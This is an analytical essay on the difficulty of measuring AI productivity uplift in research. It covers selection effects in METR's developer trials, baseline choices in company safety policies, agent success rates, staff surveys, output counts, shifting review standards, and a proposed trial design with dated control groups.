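### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable and that it would change the design (METR, 2026). More developers than before had declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

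Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI. The other four take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. She keeps those four out of the trial because random assignment could require her to do them by hand, adding 18 hours to each. The organizers see only the first six tasks and report a saving of 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 110 hours to 35, a saving of 68%.

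Developers who refuse to take part at all have the same effect on the result. If AI would save 30 of 100 developers 60% of their time and the other 70 developers 10%, the true average saving is 25%, but the trial shows 10% when those 30 refuse. Participants can also abandon tasks after random assignment. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks, the control group's average covers only the easier ones, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

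Other distortions exaggerate uplift. Someone who has used AI every day for two years may have become slower without it. If a task took her ten hours in 2021, and now takes twelve by hand and six with AI, a trial would measure a saving of 50%, but compared with 2021 she saves 40%. The 68% in the example may also be too high, because it counts 80 hours of manual work on the four long tasks, which may have been worth doing only once AI made them quick.

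Several developers in METR's study ran AI agents in parallel and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task took. That problem would remain even if no developer refused to work without AI.

METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay would persuade more people to work without AI, but would provide less evidence about long projects. Having the organizers choose the tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would also prevent selective submission, but more people would refuse to join because they could lose AI for the whole study.

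### Baselines in company safety policies

AI companies have written baselines into the policies they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI's contribution to its own development, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

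Unlike these fixed baselines, a moving baseline, such as the previous model, can hide a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose a company adds safeguards only when a release raises success at a dangerous task by at least 10 percentage points over the previous release. Success starts at 20% and rises 8 points with each release. No release triggers the safeguards, but after five releases 60% of people succeed. Measured against a fixed 2021 baseline, the second release would have triggered them.

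A fixed baseline doesn't show how much one company's decision matters. If a rival's free model already brings success to 58%, holding back a model that brings it to 60% prevents very little, even though its uplift over 2021 is 40 points. The company could use this to justify release, but its rival could justify its own release by pointing to the company's last model, and if everyone reasons this way nobody adds safeguards. Uplift over the fixed baseline is therefore the better trigger for safeguards, while uplift over the AI already available helps to estimate what withholding a particular model would achieve.

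A fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce over time. In 2026, a group limited to 2021 tools would need a search engine without AI answers, websites without chatbot-written text, and members who had not spent years learning from chatbots.

A company can instead compare its current rate of progress with its own past rate. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

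*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's November estimate of the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times, with a central value of 2. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast during that period, its total effect would be 2.4 times, not 2.

The comparison also lacks a control group, so other changes at the company could explain part of the acceleration. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of it. Readers cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

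### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the work its researchers give them, using a method described in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. An AI classifier decides whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it thinks a person would have needed.

OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November, using a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

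An agent's success rate doesn't measure uplift, because researchers still spend time writing requests and checking results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. With an agent, she spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails.

| Success rate | Average time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2.81 hours | 6% |
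| 46% (October) | 2.12 hours | 29% |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 79% (monitoring) | 1.13 hours | 62% |

In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. But if requests and checks took an hour and a half, she would need 3.12 hours on average even at October's rate and would be faster without the agent. OpenAI's figures are therefore evidence of a large improvement in what agents can do, but they don't establish any particular gain in speed.

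Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% although the agents are no better. OpenAI's September post reported notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs. It also reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate within any group of tasks that became harder. If OpenAI re-ran a fixed set of tasks with each model, it could separate improvements in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

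Some tasks also have no clear outcome. OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks when the classifier was uncertain about the outcome. If 13 tasks in 100 were uncertain and agents finished 40 of the other 87, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

On a related Anthropic index, Claude was leading 26% of the company's own AI development work by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself made some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% measures something different, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company's agents are better.

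### What staff say about their own uplift

Companies also estimate uplift by surveying their researchers. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents. If we take that answer literally, a ten-person team would accept shrinking to six to keep the agents, so each of the six must produce at least 1.67 times as much with agents as without them. The true figure could be lower, because the last four people to join a team often add less per person than the first six, and because the trade was hypothetical.

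METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because people do extra tasks that AI makes easy. METR's example is a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which saves many hours over building it by hand but matters little to the project.

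How much people say AI speeds them up depends on which tasks they have in mind, which is another choice of baseline. Suppose a researcher without AI would do only a five-hour analysis. With AI, she does that analysis in four hours and spends one more building a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours without it. She is 1.25 times as fast on the task she would have done anyway, but five times as fast on everything she now does, because work that would take 25 hours without AI takes her five. METR suspects that people in company surveys report the second kind of speedup.

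Even the value figures seem too high. Respondents retrospectively estimated their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3 times, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, though mostly in different people. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

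Estimates of uplift from AI at Anthropic have risen quickly. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that 132 Anthropic engineers claimed a 50% gain in productivity in late 2025. Cotra reports that by November 2026, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

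Cotra finds the 12 plausible because it is close to her own estimate of about 10, which she derives from the doubling in Anthropic's overall progress. Better models come from more computing and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. In her simple model, researchers need both labour and computing for experiments:

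pace of discovery = √(labour × computing)

With the same computing, making research 2.5 times as fast takes about six (2.5²) times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

The match with the staff's figure is weak support, because the square root assumes that labour and computing have equal weight, each with an exponent of 0.5. If labour's exponent were 0.7, the same acceleration would need 3.7 times the labour, and if it were 0.3 it would need 21 times. Experts disagree this much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labour acceleration of about 5 times. Anthropic had said that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times based on its figure of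 4.

Surveys of scientists outside the AI companies mostly measure what respondents hope AI will do. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Everyone in the study had signed up for ChatGPT, and their answers do not measure actual discoveries.

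### Activity and finished output

Counting what people do avoids relying on their opinions, but the measured uplift depends on what is counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared different counts for programmers. According to MIT Sloan, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

If the 180% rise in code changes and the 30% rise in releases applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve more than twice as many code changes as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 = 2.15). Some of the extra changes may be useful, such as additional tests, and some may come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The uplift a study reported would therefore depend on whether it counted code changes, releases or user downloads, with downloads showing the smallest gain.

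Work that AI does not speed up limits how much it can speed up research overall. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher who modelled how code output relates to research uplift, one reader considered a case where half the time is spent on something other than coding. If every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double research output. The amount of code can still grow much faster than the number of results when people use it to try more ideas, because trying an idea now takes little effort but good ideas are as rare as before.

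Other people may have to do the extra work that AI creates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams followed by the analytics company Faros AI. It reports that individual developers kept their gains up to May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A trial that measured only the author's time would miss these effects, just as counting conference submissions misses the reviewers' time.

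OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own research. In September it reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August 2026, and that its computing capacity had also grown a great deal. It described such figures as easy to gather but hard to interpret.

### Why paper counts and judgements of merit drift

Papers are the natural measure of finished output in science, but their value as a measure depends on a standard for acceptance that changes. Suppose a conference has 1,000 places, and two equally good groups of researchers each submit 2,000 papers. Each group gets 500 accepted. If one group then starts using AI and submits 4,000 papers of the same quality, it gets about 667 places and the group without AI gets about 333. A trial that counted acceptances would show that AI doubles a researcher's output, though the conference publishes as many papers as before.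 Half of the gap between the groups comes from the places that the group without AI lost.

If both groups adopt AI, each submits 4,000 papers and gets 500 places again, so the count shows no uplift. Real conferences fall between these cases, since ICLR expanded its programme while its acceptance rate fell. Changes in who may submit, and how often, also affect counts from one year to the next.

Acceptance rates mislead in the same way. If AI makes every paper better and reviewers raise their standards to match, the rate stays flat despite the improvement.

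An experimenter can ask experts, rather than conferences, whether each participant's work "would merit a paper", but the experts' answers depend on what they consider ordinary at the time. If the average project in an AI-assisted group scores 5 out of 10 in 2023 and 7 in 2026, and the score experts consider publishable also rises from 5 to 7, about half the projects pass in both years. The measured success rate stays flat even though the work is much better.

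Comparing groups within a single trial avoids part of this problem, because the same experts judge both. But a higher standard can still change the measured uplift. Suppose 60% of the group with AI completes a correct, routine analysis, against 20% of the control group. By 2022 standards, the uplift is 40 percentage points. By 2026, AI may have made such analyses so routine that the experts no longer think they merit a paper, and both groups would score close to zero. The scores would then be useless for measuring uplift, even though AI still helps more people do the analysis.

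The experts in that example answer the question about credit correctly, but it is a mistake to use credit to measure what people can do.

### A trial design that would hold up

A sound trial would state the date of every baseline and use more than one control group. For the invented data analysis, it could look like this:

| Group | Tools | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 baseline | Search engine without AI answers, ordinary software | about 20 |
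| Last year's baseline | An archived copy of last year's model | about 385 |
| New model | The model under test | about 385 |

Comparing the first group with the third gives the total effect of AI since 2021, and comparing the second with the third gives the effect of one release. The 2021 group is the hardest to recruit, but it can be the smallest because the organizers expect it to differ most from the third group. Paying 20 people well to give up AI for a few weeks is much easier than finding 385 who will.

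The organizers would draw the tasks from a list that specialists wrote beforehand, so nobody could hold back the ones that suit AI. The list should include problems hard enough to show gains among the strongest researchers. Everyone would stay in their randomly assigned group, and the organizers would count abandoned tasks as failures. They could do this by comparing success rates within a time limit rather than hours per finished task.

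Some people would still refuse to join. To learn about them, METR's survey report proposes repeating its question about how much people would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, but with some chance of actually taking the tools away. In the standard economic method for this, a developer states her price, say $3,000, and the organizers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is $4,000, she receives that amount and works without AI. If it is $2,000, she keeps her tools and gets nothing. Her answer doesn't affect the size of the offer, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Among people who named the same price, chance decides who loses AI, which gives a fair comparison even for those who value it highly. A few would name prices that no research budget could meet, and for them the trial would provide only a minimum.

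Judges should not know which group produced a piece of work. Writing style can reveal this, so the organizers would put every result into the same plain template before grading. The judges should be people, because AI judges have given AI-written proposals and hypotheses higher ratings than human experts did.

Judges would grade against a written scale, frozen in a stated year, with graded examples at each level. Their grading may still drift without their noticing. To detect this, the organizers could mix 20 unpublished papers from the first round into every later round. If those papers averaged 6.0 in the first round and average 5.2 now, the judges have become 0.8 points stricter, and the organizers can add 0.8 to the new scores before comparing years. The correction is rough because old papers can also score lower for good reasons, such as a method since found to be faulty.

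The frozen scale should cover whether the work is correct and what people can do with it. The judges can grade novelty separately against the current year's baseline and publish the grade with that year. A result could then show a large gain in capability and a small gain in contribution without contradiction.

A 2021 group will eventually be impossible to recruit, because new researchers will never have worked without AI. The organizers could run that group now, keep its work, and have later judges grade it blind alongside new submissions. But participants would not be randomly assigned between the old group and the new ones, so any difference in their ability or training would count as uplift. Giving both groups the same short skill test without AI would reveal some of that difference, although people trained with AI may do badly on it for the same reason that the developers in METR's study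 refused to work without AI.
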